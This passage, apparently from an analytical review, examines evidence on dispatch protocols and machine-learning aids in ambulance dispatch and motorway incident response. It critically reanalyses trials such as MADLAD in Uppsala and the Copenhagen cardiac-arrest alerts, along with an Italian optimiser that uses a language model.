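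The Danish audit *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* covers almost 200,000 calls and examines patients who died on the day of the call without having received the highest priority. The auditors judged 18 of the deaths potentially preventable, and in 13 of these the dispatcher had not followed the protocol. This suggests that departures from the protocol can be dangerous, but they are also common in calls that end well. To estimate the risk, the auditors would have needed to check a sample of similar calls from patients who survived.

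Adherence also seems to depend on the kind of emergency. Ellensen and colleagues cite a comparison of cardiac arrest calls in which operators using the scripted system in Richmond, Virginia, established whether the patient was conscious in 100% of calls, and those using the Norwegian Index did so in 97%. In their own broader sample, nurses established this within a minute in 83% of calls. The choice between a script and criteria may therefore matter little in the most obvious emergencies, where operators already know what to ask.

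Even then, operators differ in speed. In another cited study, operators who handled more than nine cardiac arrests of a particular type during the study period recognised them faster than those who handled fewer than four.

### Agreement and triage before and after adoption

The best test of whether a protocol reduces noise would give operators the same calls before and after their centre adopted it. Such tests are hard to find. The nurses on American veterans' advice lines differed widely in their decisions despite using the same software, but there was no comparison group to show how much noise the software removed.

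There is one useful before-and-after comparison of triage. In January 2015, the dispatch centre for the Swiss canton of Vaud took over the work of neighbouring Neuchâtel's centre. Vaud's nurses and paramedics used criteria-based dispatch, whereas Neuchâtel's staff had no medical training and sent most ambulances with lights and sirens to be safe. *Merger of two dispatch centres* (Moser, Mettler and colleagues, 2017) compared the dispatchers' priorities with the crews' ratings of severity for a year before the merger and a year after it. The third column below combines the two centres' counts.

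| | Vaud before | Neuchâtel before | Both before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance missions | 27,886 | 7,791 | 35,677 | 38,748 |
| All missions with lights and sirens | 56% | 81% | 62% | 40% |
| Severe cases with lights and sirens | 86% | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Less severe cases with lights and sirens | 52% | 80% | 58% | 33% |

In Moser and colleagues' study, 13% of severely ill patients did not get lights and sirens both before the merger (655 patients) and after it (690 patients). The paper reports that under-triage fell from 4.6% in Vaud and 6.5% in Neuchâtel to 3.0%, and interprets this as an improvement in safety. But it defines under-triage as the share of missions without lights and sirens in which the patient was severely ill. There were many more of these missions after the merger, mostly for patients who did not need lights and sirens, and this alone lowers the percentage.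 The real improvement was that far fewer of the less severe cases got lights and sirens.

The protocol cannot explain all of this gain. Neuchâtel had about 22% of the less severe cases before the merger. If Vaud's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate afterwards would have been about 40%, not 33%, even if none of Neuchâtel's less severe cases had received lights and sirens. Vaud's dispatchers must therefore have changed their decisions too, although they already used criteria-based dispatch. Moser and colleagues credit years of intensive training on over-triage and under-triage. The data are also less complete after the merger, when about 12% of missions lacked a severity rating or a priority, compared with under 1% in Vaud before it.

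The merger may also have made priorities in Neuchâtel less consistent. Two dispatchers who each send 81% of ambulances with lights and sirens will agree on about 70% of calls by chance. If each sends 40% that way, they will agree by chance on 52%. Replacing a blanket rule with individual assessment can therefore make dispatchers less consistent while improving their decisions.

The choice of protocol can also change how often dispatchers set the priority too low or too high. In the Swedish simulation with acted calls, *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, dispatchers gave too low a priority in 6.3% of calls with the existing criteria-based protocol and 23.4% with a new prototype. They gave too high a priority in 37.9% of calls with the existing protocol and 28.6% with the prototype. All the dispatchers already knew the existing protocol but had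 only written material and a 30-minute meeting to prepare for the prototype, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the extra under-triage.

The prototype also had four priority levels instead of three, so dispatchers had more wrong options to choose from. Merging its top two levels raised its accuracy from 48% to 66%, above the existing protocol's 55%. A service that adds priority levels should expect more apparent errors and probably more disagreement between operators, even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

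Results from a single protocol in use are less informative. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) reports median over-triage of 10.0% and under-triage of 1.5% in Novara, Italy, where dispatchers used the scripted system. Those rates look far better than the Swiss ones, but the paper gives no rates from before Novara adopted the system, and the two studies classify severity differently. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* describes both kinds of protocol as only moderately good at identifying severe cases and separating them from milder ones.

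### Traffic response plans in use

Traffic response plans have even less evidence behind them. In its account of the San Diego and Dallas systems, the Federal Highway Administration says operators seldom decline a recommended plan, but it gives no rate. It also does not compare operators' decisions, clearance times or crashes before and after the systems came into use.

If operators nearly always approve the top plan, they will respond more consistently to similar incidents, provided they enter the same location and severity. Such frequent approval could mean that the plans are good, or that operators approve them without much thought. The agency gives sensible reasons for declining a plan, such as a burst water main on the diversion route or children arriving at a school. An operator who knows about the water main should decide differently from one who does not, but a log that recorded only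 "approved" or "declined" would make this look like inconsistency.

The software can also have gaps. San Diego had over a million possible combinations of signals, signs and other measures, although the agencies seriously considered far fewer. A plan might send lorries down a road that bans them if nobody has entered the ban in the software. Drivers following their own navigation apps may also fill the diversion route before the plan takes effect. The agency concludes that heavily automated systems need more research and that agencies can benefit without them, for example by putting their operators in a shared control room.

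A traffic agency could test its plans by showing operators recordings of past incidents, with the recommended plan provided for only half of the incidents. It could then compare how often operators chose the same response with and without a plan. Experts who did not know which responses had followed a plan could judge their quality.

### Paper, screens and AI in a simulated plant

An experiment in another kind of control room compared several forms of support directly. For Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with a different kind of support:

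- paper procedures, with every alarm shown
- paper procedures, with less important alarms filtered out
- procedures on screen, with filtered alarms
- procedures on screen, with filtered alarms and advice from an AI system

The analysis covers 87 participants, each of whom faced three faults. In the easiest, automatic pressure control failed in a tank. In the next, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, which lasted 18 minutes, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

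On-screen procedures may have made performance more even. In the medium scenario, the group with paper procedures and filtered alarms had more of the best performances but also more poor ones, while the on-screen group had more in the middle (p = 0.045). This was the only significant result among 11 comparisons of the two groups in that scenario. If the format made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant result. The ratings were based on how quickly participants restored the pressure, and a direct test found no significant difference in the spread of those times (p = 0.10). The result justifies further study, but it is weak evidence that on-screen procedures reduce noise.

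The AI advice had clearer benefits in the two easier scenarios. The system combined a model built from expert knowledge with a program that had learned by trial and error to control the plant (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). It detected a fault early, then gave the operator a shortened procedure and specific values to set. Participants with this advice reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the medium scenario, their settings were also closer to the correct value. But they did not fail significantly less often in either scenario, partly because almost everyone succeeded in the easiest one.

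In the hardest scenario, the AI group did no better than the on-screen group on any measure except that it acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues conclude that paper procedures with filtered alarms worked best there. That conclusion depends on which of their two statistical models one uses to estimate the probability of success:

| Hardest scenario | Paper, all alarms | Paper, filtered alarms | On screen, filtered alarms | On screen, filtered alarms and AI |
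|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The regression treats the groups as numbers from 1 to 4 and fits a single trend across them, so it could hardly have shown that the second group did best. The Bayesian network can show such a peak, but with groups this small, the gap between 0.52 and 0.36 amounts to three or four people. A direct comparison found no significant difference in failures between the paper and on-screen groups with filtered alarms (p = 0.555). There is stronger evidence that filtering alarms helps. Among participants with paper procedures, those with filtered alarms failed significantly less often in the hardest scenario than those who saw every alarm (p = 0.034).

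These results apply best to a motorway control room where many sensor alarms arrive at once. They are weak evidence about call-takers, who have to get information from frightened people and have no dial with a correct setting. Experienced operators may also know their procedures well enough to handle routine incidents without paper or a screen. The experiment did not measure occasion noise, because each participant met each fault only once. A road agency considering similar aids would need to test them with its own operators, both during an hour with several collisions and with a single stopped car.

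## Machine-learning aids tested in ambulance dispatch

A machine-learning aid, unlike a rule-based one, draws its rules from past cases. A program searches thousands of old calls for combinations of answers, words and patient details that were associated with bad outcomes, then looks for the same combinations in new calls. It can use far more details than a person could consider in a minute, but nobody checks whether each combination makes medical sense.

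Two randomised trials have tested such aids with working dispatchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies found in a search of research published between January 2021 and August 2026, and these two are the only such trials among them. In one trial, a risk score helped Swedish dispatchers choose which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. In the other, software analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests.

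### The Swedish risk score

The Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024 and also in neighbouring Västmanland for the last six months. According to Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, nurses at the two centres take the calls and set a priority with a rule-based aid, and a separate ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. The dispatcher usually keeps one ambulance free for life-threatening calls, so shortages mainly affect low-priority patients. The trial covered situations where at least two such patients were waiting and one ambulance became available.

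The score comes from gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The trees draw on 2,367 variables. Of these, 861 are particular answers to the rule-based aid's questions, and 1,432 are words or pairs of words that appear often in the nurses' notes. The rest cover the type of call, its time and place, and the patient's age and sex. From these the program estimates the probability of four outcomes, and the score combines them with different weights:

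- an abnormal finding when the crew first checks the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness (weight 4)
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the crew, such as oxygen or medication, or a call to warn the hospital (weight 1)
- admission to hospital within 72 hours, or death within 30 days (weight 1)

The ranking depends on the weights, and so on a human judgement about which outcomes matter most. In an invented example, the program gives one patient probabilities of 30%, 5%, 60% and 40% for the four outcomes, and another patient 15%, 5%, 80% and 70%. The weighted averages are 28.75% and 27.5%, so the first patient gets the ambulance. With equal weights, the averages would be 33.75% and 42.5%, and the second patient would get it.

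Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version of the score in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*. This version predicted only hospital outcomes: admission, critical care and death within two days. The researchers tested it on 13,595 Uppsala patients from 2018 using the c-index, the probability that a patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who did not. Random guessing would give a c-index of 0.5.

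| | Nurses' priority | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The score appears to do far better than the nurses, but the nurses were also judging how urgently patients needed an ambulance, which can differ from how much hospital care they will need. Someone with a severe allergic reaction, for example, needs an ambulance at once but may need little hospital care afterwards. Spangler and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2018 if the score alone had set the priorities, with the same number of patients at each level. Among the lowest-priority patients, the share who needed critical care would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%. But the share who needed treatment from the ambulance crew would have risen from 60.5% to 75.0%, and the share whom crews took to hospital with lights and sirens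 would have risen from 1.7% to 6.1%. The MADLAD version gives most weight to what the crew finds and does.

### What dispatchers saw in the trial

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. A server then randomly either displayed the score's top-ranked patient as a recommendation or stored the recommendation without showing it. A displayed recommendation was red if the program's confidence was fairly high and orange if it was lower. Whether or not the recommendation was displayed, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then decided. The trial's registration, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch*, says that staff were "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking.

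Dispatchers had to exclude situations where the decision would depend on something other than the patients' condition, for example where one patient was much closer, was lying in the cold or already had healthcare staff with them. They also excluded calls received more than half an hour apart. These rules removed many of the good reasons for treating similar patients differently.

The researchers judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance services use to spot patients at risk of getting worse. It adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or a high temperature. The crews who measured these signs did not know whether the dispatcher had seen the aid's score. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients tied.

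The program was not trained to predict NEWS, so NEWS is a fairer test of its score than the outcomes it was trained on. But the test is not fully independent, because Spangler and colleagues chose the weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 to make the score behave much like NEWS in older data, and nobody had adjusted the dispatchers' judgement in that way. NEWS also gives no points for pain, so the trial could have counted a dispatcher's decision as a mistake when there was a good reason for it, such as sending the ambulance to an old man with a broken hip before a woman with a mild fever.

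### Large change in decisions, small change in accuracy

The main analysis covers 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients.

| | Random choice | Score hidden | Score shown | Score always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went to the score's first choice | about 47% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Ambulance went to the sickest patient (highest NEWS) | 55.7% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is an estimate of the result for the "score shown" arm with full compliance. Random choice gets more than half of the decisions right because ties count as correct. The 47% is a rough calculation that assumes nearly all the situations involved two or three patients.

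When dispatchers could not see the score, they agreed with it only slightly more often than chance would produce. When they could see it, they sent the ambulance to the patient it ranked first in 27 more situations out of every 100, but to the sickest patient in only about 6 more. Most of the changed decisions therefore either made no difference, because the patients were equally ill, or offset each other. For example, 12 of the 27 might have changed from wrong to right, 6 might have changed from right to wrong, and 9 might have been ties.

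The score cannot do much better because it is often wrong. Even if dispatchers had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to a less ill patient in 28% of situations. Its c-indexes for the four outcomes ranged from 0.583 to 0.746. A nurse had already triaged all these patients and judged none to be in immediate danger, so the most obvious differences in severity had been removed. Dispatchers alone did 7 points better than random choice, and full compliance with the score would have done 16 or 17 points better.

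Dispatchers overrode the score in about 126 of the 660 situations in which they saw it. Following it in those cases would have put the sickest patient first about 26 more times. Measured by NEWS, the overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, although some may have been based on things that vital signs do not capture.

The coloured confidence marker might have helped dispatchers choose when to override the score, since the score's first choice was the sickest patient in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones. But dispatchers followed red recommendations 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, which is practically the same. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every red recommendation and left their other decisions unchanged, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as high as if they had followed the score every time.

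Decisions were also faster with the score. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds when the score was visible and 202 seconds when it was hidden. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a faster decision may mean a shorter discussion with the nurses. The patient who got the ambulance had waited a median of 29 minutes since the call when the score was visible and 32 minutes when it was hidden. This difference is larger than the time saved after pressing the button, so part of it probably arose before then and had nothing to do with the score.

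None of these results shows that patients did better. The trial tested which patient got the first ambulance, not whether that choice prevented deaths or complications.

### How far to trust the Swedish result

The change in behaviour is well established. The 95% confidence interval for following the score's first choice was 50.0% to 58.1% without the score and 77.7% to 83.9% with it. The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Its interval runs from no gain to about 11 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers filled in some patients' missing vital signs with values drawn partly at random. They report that a different set of random draws can change whether the result is significant.

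Two secondary results also favoured the score, but neither is conclusive. The ambulance went to the patient with the worst combination of ambulance and hospital outcomes in 69.6% of situations with the score and 63.0% without it (p = 0.041). However, this analysis covers only Uppsala and uses the same outcomes that the program was trained to predict. The combination described in the trial's registration included intensive care and did not mention the crew's first findings. The average gap in NEWS between the patient sent an ambulance and those left waiting was 1.08 points with the score and 0.62 without it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.086).

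Spangler and colleagues planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason favours neither arm, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. Even the planned sample looks too small. It was meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65.3% to 70.3%. By the standard formula, that requires about 2,700 situations, and 1,500 give a chance of roughly 55%.

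The uneven sizes of the two arms are another concern. The server assigned situations at random with equal probability, but 969 went to the arm with the score and 876 to the arm without it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. It probably arose because dispatchers who did not get a recommendation tried again. Repeating a request for the same patients gave the same result, but adding another patient to the list triggered a new random assignment. The researchers excluded 350 situations, nearly all because no ambulance had gone out before the next request involving the same patients. Of these, 200 came from the arm without the score.

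If dispatchers tried again mainly when they found a choice difficult, the exclusions removed more hard cases from the arm without the score. The dispatchers' unaided accuracy would then look better than it was, and the trial would understate the score's benefit. The bias could run the other way if they retried for some other reason. Patients in the two arms were similar in age and sex, but that does not show that the choices were equally hard. The trial lost a further 250 situations because a patient declined to take part when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high.

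Dispatchers may also have become less willing to follow the score. The odds of their following it fell by an estimated 2% a month. The researchers treat this as no evidence of a change because the confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.07), but a fall of that size would halve the odds in about three years. A centre that adopts such a score should keep measuring how often dispatchers follow it after the first few months.

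### A live alert for cardiac arrest

Dispatchers have time to discuss a choice between patients who have already waited half an hour, but not a cardiac arrest, because the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. If the dispatcher recognises the arrest, they can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance comes. Copenhagen's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of arrests, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). Two of the Copenhagen system's investigators helped to write that paper, which assesses the system.

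The Copenhagen software transcribes what the caller and dispatcher say and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. The probability rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises further if the caller then mentions blue lips. When the probability passes a set threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The gasping that often follows an arrest is a valuable sign, but the developers made the software ignore background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs had set off too many false alerts.

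Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts between September 2018 and the end of 2019. What they randomised was neither dispatchers nor all emergency calls, but only calls in which the software suspected an arrest. The numbers shrank at each step:

| | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received by the centre | 226,130 |
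| Analysed by the software (overloaded servers missed the rest) | 169,049 |
| Suspected by the software | 5,847 |
| Randomised | 5,242 |
| Included in the main analysis | 654 |

Dispatchers saw the alert for half of the randomised calls. For the other half, the software only recorded when it would have appeared. The researchers then removed 4,588 calls, mostly because no arrest had taken place. Removing calls after randomisation can bias a trial if the aid affects which ones remain. About 12% of the calls in each arm remained, so there is little sign that this happened. Lee and colleagues have "some concerns" about bias in this trial, a milder rating than they give MADLAD. The researchers registered the trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began.

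Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They began giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, and this difference was also not significant.

### More sensitive software, but many false alerts

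Across all the calls it analysed, the software was more sensitive than the dispatchers. It detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, and they recognised 77.5%. It also raised many more false alarms. The figures from Blomberg and colleagues work out roughly as follows for every 10,000 emergency calls, of which about 66 concern an arrest:

| Per 10,000 calls | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
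| Arrests detected | 51 | 56 |
| False alarms | 40 | 258 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 56% | 18% |

Blomberg and colleagues put the software's positive predictive value (last row) at 17.8%. This is low even though the software wrongly flags only 2.6% of calls without an arrest, because there are about 150 such calls for every real arrest.

In nearly two thirds of the 4,283 false alerts, the centre sent the full response for a cardiac arrest anyway. Acting on all the others would have meant 1,519 more full responses, increasing journeys with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, one for every 28 extra responses. Some services would consider that worthwhile, while others could not spare the ambulances on a busy night.

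Blomberg and colleagues report dispatchers' responses only for the two arms combined, so their results do not show whether the false alerts misled dispatchers. Separate figures could have shown this, because the software raised a similar number of false alerts in each arm, 2,122 and 2,161, and only dispatchers in one arm saw them. If dispatchers in that arm had sent more full responses, the false alerts would have been the cause.

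### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not acting on the alerts, and say the dispatchers should have had more training. Staff had attended one-hour sessions, and every alert was visible during a pilot month. But the alerts had little room to improve recognition, because dispatchers also suspected a cardiac arrest in most of the calls the software flagged. Without alerts, they missed only 32 of the 336 arrests.

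The researchers calculated how many calls the trial needed by assuming that recognition would rise by 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. That was impossible in the calls they randomised, because recognition started at 90.5%. Detecting the 2.6-point difference they saw would take about 3,500 confirmed arrests, more than five times as many as they had. If that difference is real, it would mean about 17 more recognised arrests a year in Copenhagen. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it included too few arrests to show whether there is a small one.

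The timing suggests that dispatchers mostly acted as they would have without the alert. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared on screen, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the arm without alerts. Acting immediately on every alert would have saved about 20 seconds per arrest.

The instructions may have contributed to this. According to Zicari and colleagues, a dispatcher who saw an alert was supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A caller who has mistaken gasping for breathing will probably give the same answer twice. Zicari and colleagues also report that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer. A 2023 analysis of the software's errors linked many of its misses to callers who reported normal breathing, and the dispatchers were relying on the same misleading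 reports.

Dispatchers also had little chance to learn how far they could trust the alerts. The centre had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, of which about seven were correct. Dispatchers who learned something from an alert, such as which phrases should worry them, could also use it on calls without alerts. That would raise recognition in both arms of the trial and hide part of the alerts' benefit.

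Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out in January 2021.

### Neither trial compared dispatchers

Neither trial measured whether its aid made dispatchers' decisions more consistent. Both report only averages for each arm, and no two dispatchers judged the same case. The Copenhagen investigators deliberately did not compare dispatchers. They told Zicari and colleagues that doing so was not part of their task and might have damaged cooperation with the staff. They also thought the numbers were too small, which is true for judging individuals. A dispatcher handles 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, and with 15 arrests and a true recognition rate of 77.5%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Investigators could still estimate the overall spread among 65 dispatchers from several years of calls.

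MADLAD provides weak evidence that showing dispatchers the score makes their decisions more consistent. Dispatchers who could see it departed from the score's first choice 19.1% of the time on average. If two dispatchers each departed at that rate when facing the same situations, they would disagree in at most 38.2% of them, because they can disagree only when at least one departs from the score's first choice. With the score hidden, dispatchers departed from that choice 46% of the time, which is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement. The score may therefore have greatly reduced disagreement, but the dispatchers may already have agreed without it, for instance because they all favoured the patient who had waited longest.

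The server in Spangler and colleagues' trial stored a score for every situation, including those in which nobody saw it. If the records also show who was on duty, the researchers could calculate how often each dispatcher's choice matched the score in each arm. If that rate varied less between dispatchers in the arm with the score, it would mean that showing the score had reduced level noise in how closely their choices matched it. Measuring disagreement about particular patients would still require a test with repeated cases.

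A shared score does not remove differences that arise earlier in the call. The Swedish program relies on the answers and notes a nurse enters. If one nurse asks about fever and another does not, the same patient can get different scores, and dispatchers who follow those scores will carry the difference into their decisions. The Copenhagen software analyses the conversation itself, but the dispatcher's questions still affect what the caller says.

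### Models tested only on past calls

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are already using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications staff. That figure includes many uses besides advice on priorities. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

Most of the research is on models that nobody has yet used on a live call. In 11 of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, researchers built a model from old records and tested it on other records from the same source. None of the 11 studies tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to be seriously ill. Lee and colleagues rated all 11 as having a high risk of bias, although only one reviewer made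 these ratings. They left out conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears.

The largest gains in such studies can depend on what the model gives up. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, used 361,506 calls to Singapore's ambulance service. They sorted cases into critical emergencies, normal emergencies and non-emergencies, and took the paramedics' grade at the scene as the right answer. The table shows the results on calls that the models had not learned from, as shares of all cases:

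| | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre staff | 47.6% | 45.7% | 6.7% |
| Logistic regression | 52.3% | 40.8% | 6.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 58.6% | 34.0% | 7.3% |
| Random forest | 60.8% | 31.1% | 8.1% |

Wang and colleagues prefer the random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Its under-triage was about a fifth higher than that of the staff, although they describe the two as similar. In a service that responds to 190,000 calls a year, the model would produce about 28,000 fewer cases of over-triage and 2,700 more of under-triage. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those 2,700 patients would come to harm, which the study could not measure because it had no hospital data. Under-triage was also worse for some of the most common complaints, including chest pain, abdominal pain and falls.

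The researchers had tuned each model to match the staff's under-triage. The random forest matched it on the calls used for training (6.7%) but not on new ones (8.1%), probably because it had fitted some accidental patterns in the training calls. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, kept under-triage nearly level and cut over-triage by 5 percentage points. Its result is a better guide to what Singapore could gain without putting more patients at risk.

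The comparison is between a model and staff who follow a rule-based aid, rather than human judgement alone. The aid errs on the side of caution, for example by automatically giving the highest priority to any caller who reports chest pain. Much of the 45.7% therefore results from policy, and the service could reduce it by changing the rules.

Other models have not clearly outperformed people. Lee and colleagues cite one from Taiwan that predicted severe injury in road crashes with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. A South African model was 95% accurate, but it was tested on only 20 calls.

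In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that combined the words of a call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. On 2,980 past calls to the centre in Bergen, Norway, the model detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of the other calls. It also detected 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, and ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 patients whom operators had wrongly suspected of having one.

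In that dataset, 23% of the calls concerned a stroke, and about 54% of the model's alerts were correct. Strokes are much rarer among all emergency calls. Bergen had 1,303 stroke patients in two years, during which the centre took about 112,000 emergency calls. Even if all of those patients had called, only about 1.2% of calls would have concerned a stroke, and fewer than 1 in 20 alerts would have been correct. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the alert threshold. Raising it would reduce false alerts but also miss more strokes.

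## Optimisation and language models in incident response

Cercola and colleagues designed a system for Italian motorways that recommends actions, such as calling the police and then closing a lane, whereas a risk score leaves the operator to work out what to do. The operator describes the incident in ordinary language, and a language model extracts structured data from the description, such as the type of event, the place, the time and the number of vehicles. An optimiser then picks actions from a graph of past incidents, and a second language model puts them into readable sentences.

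### How the graph picks an action

Each past report becomes a chain of states linked by actions. A chain might run from a collision through a call to the police and a lane closure to a cleared road. Where two reports contain the same state, their chains join. The combined graph shows what operators did next in each state, how often they did it, how long it took and where it led.

The program starts from the states in which the incident is over and works backwards. For each earlier state s, it calculates the expected total cost of every action a:

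Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the action itself, P is the probability that it leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the expected remaining cost from s′. Suppose an action has a cost of 5.5, a 75% chance of leading to a state with a remaining cost of 20, and a 25% chance of leading to one with a remaining cost of 60. Its expected total cost is 5.5 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35.5. The program recommends the action with the lowest total.

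A new incident rarely matches an old one exactly, so the program looks for the most similar state in the graph. It multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. A feature gets a high weight if it is common among incidents that operators handled in one way and rare among the others. An injury therefore counts for more than the exact kilometre when the question is whether to call an ambulance.

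Suppose an injury has a weight of 5 and each vehicle a weight of 1. A new crash involves two vehicles and an injured driver. The program compares it with two old crashes, one with three vehicles and an injury, and one with two vehicles and no injury. The distances are 1 and 5, so the program follows the first. If the operator forgets to mention the injury, the distances become 6 and 0, and the program follows the second, in which perhaps nobody called an ambulance. Two operators who describe the same crash differently can still get different advice.

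The language model that fills in the data can also make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote warning messages for vehicles from pictures of the road. Its messages nearly always had the correct format, but it was poor at identifying which lanes were open. An optimiser using those messages would not detect a wrong lane number.

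### A cost rule that favours custom

The cost of a single action is:

c(s, a) = T(s, a) + penalty / n(s, a)

The program scores each action as T + P/n, where T is the time the action takes, n is the number of times operators have taken it in that state, and P is a penalty. Cercola and colleagues set P to the average time of an action. If that is 10 minutes, a 5-minute action that operators have taken 20 times scores 5 + 10/20 = 5.5, and a 4-minute action that they have taken once scores 4 + 10/1 = 14. The program selects the action with the lower score, which here is the familiar one, although the other is a minute faster.

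This is reasonable, because one fast result may have been luck. The program would recommend the 4-minute action after operators had taken it seven times (4 + 10/7 ≈ 5.4). But if operators follow the program's advice, they will rarely try that action and may never take it seven times. The rule can therefore turn a past habit into a standard, whether the habit was good or bad.

The rule also counts only time. In another invented example involving broken-down lorries, operators set a warning sign before calling for recovery in 20 cases and called for recovery straight away in 15. Setting the sign takes 2 minutes, and recovery takes 30 minutes either way. With the same penalty, the first course comes to 2.5 + 30.5 = 33 and the second to about 30.7, so the program leaves out the sign, although most operators had set it. A second crash would count against this choice only through the extra time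 needed to clear it, and only if the records contained such crashes. The system shows operators a separate forecast of the chance of a further event, but that forecast does not affect its recommendations.

Past operators may also have had reasons that the reports leave out. Suppose they sent nobody when the camera showed a driver already changing a wheel, and sent a patrol when the driver looked lost. If the reports describe both cases as "car stopped on the hard shoulder", sending nobody will look like the faster solution for both. The optimiser would then be learning, in part, which incidents were easy.

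### Leaving the decision to a language model

Cercola and colleagues also built a version in which a language model, GPT-4o mini, makes the decision alone. In a technique called retrieval, a search program finds past incidents with similar descriptions and the relevant parts of the company's 600-page manual, and adds them to the model's instructions. The researchers also instructed the model to reason step by step.

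The model had no instructions on whether to prioritise the manual or past practice. It seemed to follow the manual for unfamiliar incidents and past practice for incidents already in its database. The researchers find this satisfactory, but it could create a new inconsistency, since two similar breakdowns might get different responses if only one has a close match in the database.

### What the Italian tests measured

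The researchers tested both versions on 300 incidents, split evenly among breakdowns, collisions and other events. In each category, 50 incidents came from the records available to the systems and 50 were new.

The first test scored the recommended actions by their similarity to the manual's. A program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The score subtracts the similarity between the manual's text and a random string of letters:

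score = (similarity − random similarity) / (1 − random similarity)

If the similarity is 0.9 and the random similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Both versions scored well, except on breakdowns. The manual lists several actions for a breakdown, but in practice some drivers restart their cars and leave, so both versions often recommended doing nothing, which lowered their scores.

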